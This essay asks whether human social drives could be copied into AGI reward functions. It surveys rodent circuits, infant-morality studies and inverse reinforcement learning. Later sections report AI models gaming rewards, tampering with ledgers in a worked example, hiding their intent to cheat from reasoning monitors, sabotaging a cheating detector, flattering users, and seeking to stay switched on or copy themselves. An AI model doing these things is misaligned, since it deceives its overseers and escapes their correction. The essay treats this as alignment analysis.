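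Pair bonding is one of the best-studied social drives, but after decades of work the account of it is still at least incomplete. Researchers are still working out which brain regions are involved. *Sexual coordination in a whole-brain map of prairie vole pair bonding* proposes that one network is active during mating, another as the bond forms and a third once it is established.

This suggests that a brief description of a human drive's chemistry is a poor basis for copying it, since "oxytocin causes bonding" would have been misleading even as an instruction for building an artificial vole.

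### Barrett's objection

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues in *How Emotions Are Made* (2017) that nobody is born with a circuit for anger or fear. In her view, the brain interprets sensations from the body using concepts learned from other people, so a racing heart might become fear before an exam and excitement before a concert.

Barrett points out that researchers have looked for decades without finding one pattern of brain activity, bodily change or facial expression that always accompanies a particular emotion. She accepts that animals have circuits for freezing, fleeing and attacking, but objects to calling any of them a fear circuit. A frightened animal might do any of those things, and a frightened person might sit still and smile.

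Some older experiments fit her view. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* describes how the psychiatrist Jules Masserman stimulated the hypothalamus of cats. The cats seemed emotional until he turned off the current, and a cat could go on drinking milk during the stimulation. He also saw emotional behaviour in cats after removing the hypothalamus. He concluded that the stimulation produced mechanical displays, not real emotions. *Differential Hemispheric Lateralization of Emotions and Related Display Behaviors* also places emotional experience in the forebrain, and cites patients who reported vivid feelings when surgeons stimulated areas such as the temporal lobe.

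Byrnes can accept much of this, since he doesn't expect one innate circuit per English word either. His view requires innate signals that make some situations feel better or worse and that learned concepts can build on, but it doesn't require the feeling itself to be located in the hypothalamus.

Barrett also allows for some innate feeling, since she thinks even newborns can feel pleasant or unpleasant, and calm or worked up. Her disagreement with Byrnes is therefore partly about how many innate signals there are, and the mouse experiments support Byrnes on this point. Hunger and isolation are both unpleasant, but Liu and colleagues found cells that respond to isolation and not to hunger. A lonely mouse with only a general signal for feeling bad wouldn't know whether to look for food or company.

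The same experiments also answer Masserman's doubts, at least for loneliness. Mice avoided the place where the isolation cells became active. When Liu and colleagues stimulated those cells before a reunion, the mice then sought more contact, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. This would not happen if the cells triggered only a mechanical display. Nobody knows whether the mice feel lonely the way people do, but an engineer who wants to copy the drive only needs to know what it makes the mice seek.

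Barrett's view is more plausible for guilt than for loneliness. People may learn guilt by combining a few simpler signals, such as distress at someone's tears and fear of losing their affection, with what their community teaches them about right and wrong. If so, the brain has no guilt circuit, and a machine would need the simpler signals and something like a human upbringing to learn guilt.

### Which human drives have a rodent counterpart

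It is harder to tell how far rodent findings apply to compassion than to parental care or guilt. In 2021 Weizhe Hong's laboratory found that mice groom companions that have just been stressed, and traced this behavior to cells in the amygdala that send signals to the medial preoptic area. In 2016 James Burkett and colleagues found that prairie voles also comfort a stressed mate, but meadow voles don't. These animals might be trying to make their companions feel better, or might only be calming themselves. Either way, they are responding to an animal in front of them, whereas people also feel compassion for strangers they have only read about.

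| Human drive | Nearest finding in rodents | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Care of young | Preoptic galanin cells that both sexes need for normal care | How a human baby's face or cry has its effect |
| Loneliness | Preoptic and brainstem cells that respond to isolation | Why people get relief from conversation |
| Aggression | Ventromedial cells that make a mouse attack | Revenge, spite and anger at an insult |
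| Compassion for adults | Grooming of stressed companions | Concern for people who are absent or unknown |
| Guilt | No known circuit | Whether it has an innate circuit of its own |
| Fairness | No known circuit | Anger on behalf of other people |
| Pride | No known circuit | Pleasure in other people's good opinion |

The last three are hard to detect in animals because behaviour that resembles them may have another cause. In 2009 Alexandra Horowitz tested 14 dogs for the guilty look that many owners think they see after a dog misbehaves. She told some owners, falsely, that their dog had eaten a forbidden treat. The dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten it. Lina Oberliessen and colleagues reported in 2016 that rats avoid a choice that gives a neighbour more food than they get. Disliking a smaller share is only part of fairness, since people also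 object when someone cheats a stranger.

If Byrnes is right that pride and compassion come from the same circuit, researchers may not need to find an animal that feels pride. They could look in mice for his proposed signal for thinking about another individual, starting in the medial preoptic area, where Dulac's laboratory found the cells for parenting and reunion. Studying mice could then reveal much of the circuit's design, leaving researchers to work out only how human faces, voices and words activate the circuit.

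If guilt and fairness depend on circuits that evolved after humans and chimpanzees split from their common ancestor, researchers won't find those circuits by experimenting on mice. They would need to study the human hypothalamus, for example by comparing its wiring with a chimpanzee's. They couldn't test their findings by switching cells on and off, as they can in mice.

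## Whether drives can be specified from behaviour without mapping circuits

Human social drives are hard to study inside the brain, but anyone can watch people comfort a child, share a meal or take offence. Psychologists and ethologists (who study animals' natural behaviour) could use such observations to describe what triggers each social drive and what it makes people seek. Programmers could then write code with the same triggers and goals. If this worked, they wouldn't have to wait for neuroscientists to find the cells behind compassion, and it would matter much less if cortical learning were reverse-engineered before the drive circuits were understood.

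### Writing down what a drive does

The best argument for specifying drives from behaviour is that engineers need a drive's function, not its wiring. A program that rewards a robot for recharging when its battery is low serves the same function as hunger, whichever chemical messengers the hypothalamus uses.

Byrnes works partly from behaviour. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he starts with young children's fear of strangers and asks what simple rule could produce it. He supposes that the brainstem detects an adult by sight, sound and smell, and makes the child afraid unless the cortex has learned to predict safety. A stranger therefore frightens the child at first, but if the stranger stays and plays, the child is relaxed at the next visit. His rule for envy gives a negative reward when a person is unhappy and senses that someone else is happy. A programmer could write either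 rule in a few lines, though Byrnes offers them as simplified sketches and doesn't insist that human brains work like this.

Byrnes also relies on behaviour to decide which drives are innate. For example, he thinks people have an innate wish to be liked and admired, because children crave admiration from an early age even when it gains them nothing. He would rather hear that Tom Hanks thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. The wish seems to exist in every culture, but its strength varies greatly from person to person, which Byrnes thinks is typical of innate drives. By contrast, scratching an itch with the fingernails is learned, and nearly everyone learns it.

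The fingernail example weakens his argument because he considers the habit both universal and learned. Learned tastes, such as taste in music, also vary a great deal. His evidence makes an innate wish for admiration plausible, but it doesn't rule out learning.

Specifying drives from behaviour has had some success with curiosity. Carnegie Mellon University's *What a virtual zebrafish can teach us about autonomous AI* describes a simulated fish that explores out of a kind of curiosity. Without any prior training, it behaved like a real zebrafish, and its internal activity resembled that of a real fish's brain. Comparing internal activity required brain recordings, so the team didn't rely on behaviour alone.

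### Agents with hand-written drives

A volunteer project called aintelope set out to build agents with a much wider range of instincts. Its members studied Byrnes's framework and announced their plans in 2022. By then, according to *Brain-like AGI project aintelope*, they had built a toy world with a simple learning agent and collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources.

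The aintelope team was unpaid until September 2023, when a grant began to support two members for six months. *aintelope project update* described work on agents with several instincts at once, but reported no agent that had learned to treat others well. The founder, Gunnar Zarncke, has since moved on to another problem, and Foresight Institute's page *Gunnar Zarncke* lists his 2026 project as a method for finding agents inside complex systems.

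The most concrete results come from *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024). Roland Pihlakas, a team member partly funded through aintelope, tested agents on a grid of 25 squares. In one test, an agent lost points if its food level fell too low or rose too high. In another, two agents shared a single food source that only one could use at a time, and each gained points when it let the other eat. He trained several standard learning programs for about a million steps, then compared them with random moves and with rules he wrote by hand. He also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024.

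| Task | Random moves | Best trained program | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food level within a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Share one food source | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The trained programs learned to eat as much as possible, but they did no better than random moves at keeping their food level within a range, and they were poor at sharing. These results come from tests in which the layout of the grid kept changing. When the layout stayed the same, the best sharing score rose to about −4, far below the hand-written rules' score of 48.5. GPT-4o-mini shared better than the trained programs, but Pihlakas could afford only one run of each test.

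These results are mainly evidence about the learning programs, which had the drives he meant them to have but couldn't learn how to satisfy them. A learner as good as the cortex might do so easily. The title of *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) suggests that the learner's design can also help with competing needs. The paper's agents had to keep several internal levels near fixed targets, and each level fell while they looked after the others.

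One of Pihlakas's tests showed how easily a programmer can leave something out. It rewarded agents for eating food that grew back more slowly as it became scarce. His hand-written rules covered eating but not leaving enough food to regrow, and they scored 0.64. Random moves scored 9.04, because an agent that wandered about gave the food time to spread.

A less obvious gap in the sharing test is that it cannot distinguish an agent that wants its companion to eat from one that wants its companion to be well fed. The two would act alike because an agent gains points whenever its companion eats, and nobody can eat too much. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to see what each did with a companion that was already full.

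### Muffled cries

The same problem is more serious for compassion. Suppose a programmer watches parents comfort crying babies and writes a drive to reproduce that behaviour. A "quiet drive" would reward the agent when the cries stop, and a "relief drive" would reward it when the baby's pain ends. In ordinary life the cries usually stop because the pain has ended, so both drives lead the agent to comfort the baby.

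Now suppose the agent can close a thick door. Success earns 10 points under either drive, minus 3 for the effort of comforting the baby or 1 for the effort of closing the door.

| Action | Score under the quiet drive | Score under the relief drive |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Comfort the baby | 7 | 7 |
| Close the door | 9 | −1 |

Suppose one agent has a drive to relieve a baby's pain and another has a drive for quiet. If the only way to stop the crying is to soothe the baby, both agents will soothe it, and no amount of watching would reveal which drive an agent had. If the agents can shut a door against the noise, the one that wants quiet will do so and leave the baby in pain. A machine might not need a door, since it could turn down its own microphone.

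People seem to have both kinds of motive. Byrnes points out in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that sharing someone's suffering can move a person to help, or to shut the sufferer out, as in compassion fatigue.

The relief drive is also harder to specify than it looks, because it needs an estimate of the baby's pain. In Byrnes's model, learned thought assessors supply that estimate. A parent who closes the door knows the baby is still crying, so the estimate stays high and the parent still feels bad. The two drives therefore differ in whether the reward depends on the sound or on everything the parent knows. Even the relief drive can be satisfied without helping the baby, since the parent could lower the estimate by thinking about something else.

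### Why behaviour doesn't fix the reward

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved a more general result about inverse reinforcement learning, which means working backwards from an agent's behaviour to its reward function. Suppose an observer knows exactly how the world works and sees the agent choose the best action in every situation. A reward function R fits this behaviour if, for every alternative action a,

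(P* − Pₐ)V ≥ 0, where V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R

V lists the long-term value of each situation if the agent keeps acting as observed. P* gives the probabilities of moving between situations under the observed actions, and Pₐ gives them under the alternative. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount on later rewards, which was 0.9 in the mouse-in-the-maze example. The condition means that the observed action leads, on average, to situations at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to.

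Many reward functions meet this condition. One that sets every reward to zero always does, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell suggested favouring rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin, which rules out the all-zero function. But this method couldn't distinguish the quiet drive from the relief drive in a house without a door, because comforting beats doing nothing by 7 points under both.

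People also make mistakes, which makes their drives harder to infer from behaviour. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treated behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. A father who comforts his baby might want her to feel better and be good at getting what he wants. He might instead want her to suffer and always choose the action that serves that goal worst, or he might want nothing and be following a fixed routine. All three explanations fit everything he does. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the absurd ones can be about as simple as the sensible one.

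An observer therefore has to assume something about how competent people are. This is easy in the father's case, since nobody seriously thinks parents are trying to hurt their babies and failing. The muffled cries are a bigger obstacle in practice, because the ambiguity remains even if the father is perfectly competent.

*An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability* (2025) proposes reducing the ambiguity by having an AI model how people's feelings arise from signals inside their bodies. This would rule out some reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well. It may help, but it requires biological evidence as well as behavioural evidence.

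### Evidence that can narrow the choice

Behaviour in unusual environments can provide further evidence. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proved in 2016 that an observer who can put a perfectly rational agent into any environment can recover its rewards as completely as theory allows, with fairly few experiments. People aren't perfectly rational, but psychologists can still observe how they act when given options they don't normally have.

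Daniel Batson and colleagues did this in 1981. Students watched a woman called Elaine, actually an actor on film, apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some students could leave after two of her ten trials, while others would have to watch them all. Among students who believed Elaine was unlike them, 64 per cent took her place if they had to keep watching, but 18 per cent did if they could leave. Among those who believed she was like them, 91 per cent took her place even though they could leave.

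The same situation brought out something like the quiet drive in some students and something like the relief drive in others, depending on how they saw Elaine. But each group had only 11 students. Leaving the room also doesn't stop someone from thinking about Elaine, so the students who helped may have wanted to get rid of an unpleasant thought. No experiment can recreate the situation that matters most for AGI, in which one agent could overpower everyone else.

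People with unusual nervous systems also provide evidence. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 people who had been unable to feel pain since birth. These people judged pain from faces about as well as others did. But they gave lower pain ratings than others when they watched films of injuries without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction. A programmer would therefore be wrong to assume that people recognise pain only by recalling their own. Brain damage later in life can provide similar evidence if it removes one reaction and spares others.

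Developmental evidence can rule out some learning-based explanations, as with the newborns who followed faces within an hour of birth. Comparisons between species can rule out others. Unlike prairie voles, meadow voles don't comfort a stressed mate, although both can presumably hear and smell that something is wrong, so a general dislike of distress signals is unlikely to explain the comforting. But none of this evidence identifies a unique reward function, and some of the best-known behavioural findings have proved hard to repeat.

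### Whether babies prefer helpers

If babies prefer people who help others, an engineer might want to give a machine that preference as an innate drive. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that kept failing to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. The team concluded that the ability to judge individuals by how they treat others is innate.

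Damian Scarf and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, so babies might have chosen the helper because they associated it with the fun of bouncing. When the team made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) that the climber has to look towards the top for babies to tell what it wants. In her experiments, where the climber looked mattered more than the bouncing.

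Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. In the original study of a version where a puppet tries to open a box, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to replicate this result and failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill version with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 babies chose the helper, as expected by chance.

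Lucca, Yuen and colleagues reported the largest test in 2024, in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Thirty-seven laboratories, including Hamlin's, tested 1,018 babies between five and a half and ten and a half months old, and could use the results of 567. Only 49 per cent chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an object with no face or goal, 56 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from half. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the preference in the hill experiment is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

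A preference might still appear in other situations. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* combined 181 published and unpublished results from 4,036 babies and young children, and found that 64 per cent preferred the kinder character. Larger studies found smaller effects. This often happens when failed small studies go unreported, but the analysis detected no sign of missing studies.

In July 2026, Hamlin's group reported a clear success with a different story in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026). Babies watched filmed puppet shows in which one rabbit always returned a bear's lost ball and another always took it away. Afterwards, 22 of 24 babies looked longer at the helpful rabbit, which they watched for about 10 seconds on average, compared with 7 for the other. In a second experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and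 then did the opposite once. Only 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and the other analyses gave mixed results. When the exception came first, the babies showed no reliable preference.

The 2026 result is strong evidence that eleven-month-olds notice the difference between a helper and a hinderer, at least in simple stories. But a baby's looking at someone doesn't show that the baby likes them, and Woo and colleagues accept that either evolution or experience could explain how people form such impressions. By eleven months, a baby has had plenty of time to learn that helpful people are worth watching. An engineer would also have to decide how a machine should judge someone who is usually kind, as most people are, and the experiments offer little guidance on that.

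### Fairness as instinct or custom

Even with a solid result from babies, we wouldn't know how much of adult morality an engineer has to supply as innate drives. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks very little of it is innate. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argued that children learn many distinctively human ways of thinking from the people around them, much as they learn to read. In her view, genes provide a starter kit that includes tolerance of other people, attention to faces and voices, and powerful general learning. She has since extended the argument to norms, proposing that people follow rules and punish those who break them because of ordinary reward learning and explicit teaching, without mechanisms specific to norms.

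The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others think natural selection produced machinery that makes children look for rules and object when someone breaks them. Three-year-olds will protest if a puppet plays a game differently from how an adult has just shown them. Heyes can answer that adults have already spent years correcting these children.

In 2015, Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues studied 866 pairs of children in seven societies. One child in each pair could accept an unequal division of sweets or reject it, in which case neither child got any. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies rejected offers that gave them less than their partner. Older children also rejected offers that gave them more, but only in Canada, Uganda and the United States.

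This suggests that disliking a smaller share may be innate and that refusing a larger one depends on culture. But people everywhere can learn the same reaction, and custom can suppress an innate one. Byrnes's proposed drive for approval combines the two explanations, since children would innately want admiration and learn from their society what earns it.

The answer affects how much engineers would have to build. If Heyes is right, they would need something like her starter kit and a way to give the machine a human upbringing, but not a fairness drive. If Henrich is right, a machine with the same upbringing might learn all the rules of fairness without caring whether anyone followed them. Engineers couldn't tell these possibilities apart by watching ordinary children, who all have both human genes and a human culture.

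### What circuits would add

Recording from neurons and tracing their wiring could show what a reward depends on, which behaviour often leaves open. To tell the quiet drive from the relief drive in an animal that comforts its companions, researchers could find the cells that make a companion's distress unpleasant and then block the sound of its cries. If the cells stopped firing at once, the animal would have something like the quiet drive. If they kept firing because the animal had learned that its companion was still hurt, their activity must depend on some estimate of the companion's state. The animal's choices are less informative because they also reflect how tired, hungry or frightened it is.

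Mapping circuits could also reveal settings that take a long time to affect behaviour, such as the pause in learning that keeps empathy from fading in Byrnes's model. A programmer working only from behaviour could easily leave out this pause. The machine would then seem compassionate in its first tests but become less so with each encounter, and its owners might not notice until they depended on it.

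Observing behaviour would still be necessary, since nobody can tell what a circuit is for without seeing what the animal does. Behaviour may be nearly enough to specify drives with simple triggers, such as curiosity or attention to faces, because a rough copy will do and engineers can correct it by trial and error. Compassion is harder to specify this way because a wrong version can pass every ordinary test.

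A map of the human circuit might also reveal motives that engineers would not want to copy. If people comfort babies partly to stop the noise, a faithful copy would include that motive, and engineers would have to know which part of the circuit produced it before they could change the design.

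## What an AGI built without social drives would be rewarded for

If builders get the cortical learning algorithm before anyone can specify compassion, whether from brain circuits or from behaviour, their machine will still need a reward function, and they will have to base it on something they can already measure or write down.

Silver and Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, propose in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents learn mainly from acting in the world, with rewards based on measurable results. A health assistant's reward might depend on its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's on exam results. They also list profit, sales and "likes" as possible signals. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, and *Era of Experience* (2026) puts its first funding round at around a billion dollars.

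### Curiosity alone

Curiosity is the easiest drive to add, but a machine with no other drive might study patterns forever and never do anything useful, as Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems*.

A curious machine that took an interest in people would still have no reason to protect them. It would get as much reward from learning how a town copes with a famine as from learning how it celebrates a wedding, if both were equally new to it. Builders who want a product will probably use curiosity to start the learning, then add a reward for the work they want done.

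### Profit

A company might reward its AGI for profit. Byrnes gives the example of a reward based on a bank balance, which he expects to fail once the AGI can find strategies such as hacking the bank's website. Its behaviour could change suddenly at that point.

Suppose a machine keeps a company's accounts and earns one point for each dollar of profit in the ledger. A month of honest work earns 100. The machine could instead spend the month trying to alter the ledger, which pays 1,000,000 if it succeeds and costs nothing if it fails. If p is the chance of success, tampering earns more on average when

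p × 1,000,000 > 100

so a machine that maximises its expected reward switches once p is above 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent. At 0.009 per cent it does honest work every month, and nobody watching could distinguish it from a machine that would never touch the ledger.

This threshold is so low because the prize is 10,000 times a month's honest earnings and failure is free. Other assumptions give different thresholds:

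| Change to the example | Tampering pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| The machine can tamper and still do its honest work | 0% |
| Failure costs 10,000 | 1% |
| Failure costs 1,000,000 | 50% |
| After a failure, the owners shut the machine down and it loses ten years of honest earnings | 1.2% |
| The machine thinks there is a 99% chance that altered figures will earn it nothing | 1% |
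| The machine is mildly averse to risk | 9.5% |
| The machine is strongly averse to risk | 63% |

Penalties raise the chance of success a machine needs before misconduct is worthwhile, but never to 100 per cent, because the machine is penalized only if it fails. A more capable machine can also improve its chances by planning better and concealing what it did.

The last two rows use a formula that a reader suggested in a comment on Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025). It replaces a reward of w with 1 − e^(−aw), so that each extra point matters less than the one before. The table uses 0.001 and 0.01 for a, which sets how risk-averse the machine is. The reader thinks such a machine would choose a modest, reliable reward over a gamble on seizing power. That is plausible while the gamble is a bad one, but Byrnes warns in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that a machine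 with no concern for people and a fear of getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan.

Limiting the reward would work better. If the machine could never earn more than 100 in a month, even a successful fraud would earn it no more than a normal month's work. But fraud would still earn more than a bad month's work, and a company that wants to maximize profit has a reason not to set a limit.

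Another approach is to make the machine doubt its reward function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) treats the reward a programmer wrote as imperfect evidence of what the programmer wanted. If the machine thought its owners were more likely to count a fraud as a loss of 1,000,000 than as a gain of the same size, it would never tamper. But this works only if the machine is already trying to do what its owners want, and builders don't know how to create that motive.

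The calculation also assumes that the machine maximises reward even in situations it has never encountered, but learned values can differ from the reward function. Byrnes points out that many people refuse addictive drugs, even though they would find them intensely rewarding. After years of honest bookkeeping, a machine might reject fraud in the same way. It might also come to favour a harmful plan that its programmers never thought to penalise. If the plan were for the machine to copy itself onto computers outside the company, a penalty afterwards would come too late.

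### Why most goals make power useful

One danger is that the machine could tamper with its reward. Another is instrumental convergence. Even a machine that pursued the intended goal would have reasons to gain resources and stay switched on, and this could bring it into conflict with people.

*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton, gives the example of a machine whose reward is its user's score in a Spanish exam five years from now. The machine could use money to hire tutors, fund research into better teaching, or bribe whoever runs the exam. Copies of the machine could earn or steal more money. None of this would work if the user switched the machine off next week.

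A simple example shows why this applies to so many goals. Suppose a machine will end up in one of ten situations. It ends up in the first if its owners switch it off, and it can choose any of the other nine if it stays on. If its goal is random, each situation is equally likely to be the one it values most, so it does better by staying on in nine cases out of ten. If money would let it choose among 99 other situations instead of nine, it would do better by staying on in 99 cases out of 100. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

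Programmers don't choose goals at random, and Turner's results are about agents that choose perfectly. The argument also depends on the agent's goals being about outcomes. Byrnes illustrates a different kind of goal with a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and back again. The customer is wasting money if he cares which pizza he eats, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth.

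A machine could similarly care about both how it acts and the result. Byrnes has suggested one that scores each plan twice, once for how many paperclips it will produce and once for whether people remain in control throughout. The second score has to cover the whole plan, because a machine that judged plans only by whether people end up in control could seize power now and hand it back later. But a programmer would still have to connect "people remain in control" to the machine's own learned concepts, which is the symbol grounding problem again.

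### Approval from people

Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines many measures into one reward, so that no single measure controls the machine. They would adjust the combination using people's reports of how satisfied they are. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already proposed learning the reward function from users' feedback.

Developers have trained chatbots in a similar way for years. People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This is an advance over hand-written rewards, because people can recognise a helpful or considerate answer even when they can't define one. It has made language models much more useful and polite.

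Silver said in a podcast that feedback might also prevent a disaster. A machine told to make paperclips would notice if its factories began to distress people, and would change its goal. Byrnes replies that the machine could also get better feedback by threatening people or altering them so that they showed less distress. He imagines a system with 100 measures and an adjustable weight on each, and argues that choosing the weights cleverly doesn't help if every possible combination rewards something dangerous. He hasn't proved that every combination does, but his objection applies to any that relies on people's reports, since a powerful enough machine could control those reports.

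Byrnes doubts that a young machine would learn to earn approval honestly, and keep the habit, just because it couldn't coerce anyone. He thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. People react at once to how honest someone seems, but may never find out whether that person was honest.

There is some evidence for his view. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said one cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a study presented the same year, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on feedback about difficult reading questions and programming problems. The models became little or no better at the tasks, but people with limited time to check mistook wrong answers for right ones more often, by 24 percentage points for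 reading and 18 for programming.

### A language model as judge

A builder could instead use a language model to judge whether each action is kind, honest or obedient. A reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* pointed out that AI companies already do something like this when they use one model to turn a written set of principles into a training signal for another.

Such a judge would solve a problem that once looked very hard. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programmers who wanted a machine to promote happiness would have to define happiness in the machine's programming language. Today's language models can explain why drugging people isn't a good way to make them happy, and apply the idea to cases nobody has written about. Using these models makes it much easier to build the joy detector that LeCun's design would need.

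However, a good planner can find the judge's mistakes even if they are rare. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If the machine proposed a single harmful plan at random, the judge would almost certainly reject it. But a machine that searched through a million harmful plans would find about 100 that the judge approved.

In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues found an extreme case of such mistakes. When they asked language models to check answers against a correct solution, the models often accepted an "answer" that was just a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:". The team had discovered the problem when a model in training stopped solving its problems and learned to write only short openings like these. They fixed it by training a new judge on about 20,000 examples of empty answers, so particular loopholes are easy to close once someone has noticed them. A loophole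 is much harder to notice when the judge's mistake looks like good conduct to people too.

### What cheating by language models shows

Language models also cheat when the reward comes from a test instead of a judge. In June 2025 the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks. On one task, it was supposed to make a program faster but altered the timer instead. Being able to identify what users wanted did not prevent the cheating. When METR asked o3 whether it had done what the user wanted, its answer was no all ten times.

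Earlier that year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. A second model that read its written reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, whereas one that saw only its actions caught 60 per cent. The team then penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. It kept cheating but often no longer wrote down its intention. This closely matches Byrnes's warning that a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught lying.

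Learning to cheat can also lead to other bad behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a model that had been given text describing ways to cheat on programming tests and then learned to use them in training. When researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the other bad behaviour.

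One reader argued that companies will have to solve reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend) to make very capable systems, since a system that fakes its results isn't much use. Byrnes replied in April 2025 that companies would probably fix o3's dishonesty soon without any new ideas, because they could easily penalise obvious cheating. He was worried about later systems that could hide their cheating. His prediction was at best partly right, because OpenAI's agents were still attacking another company's servers during a test in July 2026.

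In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that language models get their decency, like their common sense, from imitating people. A brain-like learner would instead search for whatever achieved its goals, and would copy people only if it had a reason to.

If he is right, the evidence of cheating applies to brain-like learners better than the evidence of good behaviour does. Learning from rewards produced the cheating, and a brain-like machine would do much more of that learning. Anthropic's result may not apply as well. Its model may have linked cheating with sabotage because human writing links them. A machine that hadn't learned to imitate that writing might cheat on tests without becoming hostile in general.

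### A field of reward function design

Byrnes called for a new research field in 2025 to address this lack of a good option. The reward function is a tiny part of a learning machine's code, but nobody knows what reward function would make a machine care about people. He wants researchers to look for one by studying the brain and by inventing new kinds of reward.

Byrnes thinks the most important difference between human social drives and ordinary AI rewards is that the human drives also depend on thoughts. Most AI rewards depend only on what the machine does and what happens in the world. He imagines an all-powerful being that offers to get his wife a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he would refuse because thinking about the aliens' suffering would feel bad. A machine whose reward depended only on visible behaviour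 would lose no reward by pressing the button.

This suggests giving a machine rewards that depend on its thoughts, but the machine might then learn to think in ways that its reward function couldn't interpret. Something similar happened in Baker's experiment, where the model changed what it wrote when the team penalised its reasoning. In Byrnes's theory, the human brain partly avoids this problem by pausing some kinds of learning at the right moments. Nobody has tested whether that would work in a capable machine.

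His complaint that researchers ignore reward functions is too broad for AI, where some researchers had studied them for years. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, classified the ways rewards can go wrong and proposed remedies for each. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* reports that experts typically write reward functions by trial and error. These findings support his view that the usual methods are poor, and trial and error is also the method most likely to fail with a machine that can anticipate being corrected.

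Chen and Macosko suggest that alignment is hard because the objectives are too simple. Developers train a large model first and then adjust it with a reward inferred from people's preferences, whereas evolution gave animals many drives that check one another. They call the problem one of "architectural under-specification".

Opposing drives can prevent some extremes. An animal that gets tired and thirsty won't eat forever. But adding drives isn't enough, since a machine with 50 rewards that it can cheat on may learn to cheat on all 50. Chen and Macosko's examples also show complicated sets of drives going wrong. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, so they now arrive at the wrong time for plants that respond to a warming climate. People's appetites evolved when sugar was scarce, so many people now eat too much of it. An AGI could change its surroundings much faster than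 in either case, so its drives would need to keep working in conditions that nobody had tested.

### Whether human drives would be safe

Even if neuroscientists explained human social drives in time, builders wouldn't want to copy all of them. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes schadenfreude and a drive to pick fights with enemies, both of which Byrnes thinks programmers could and should leave out.

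Status-seeking would be harder to remove, because Byrnes traces it to the same approval reward as pride in being honest and helpful. A machine with only sympathy might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, since that would produce a lot of pleasure. Byrnes wants to include the approval reward so that the machine also takes pride in respecting what people want. But a very powerful machine that wanted admiration could brainwash people into admiring it.

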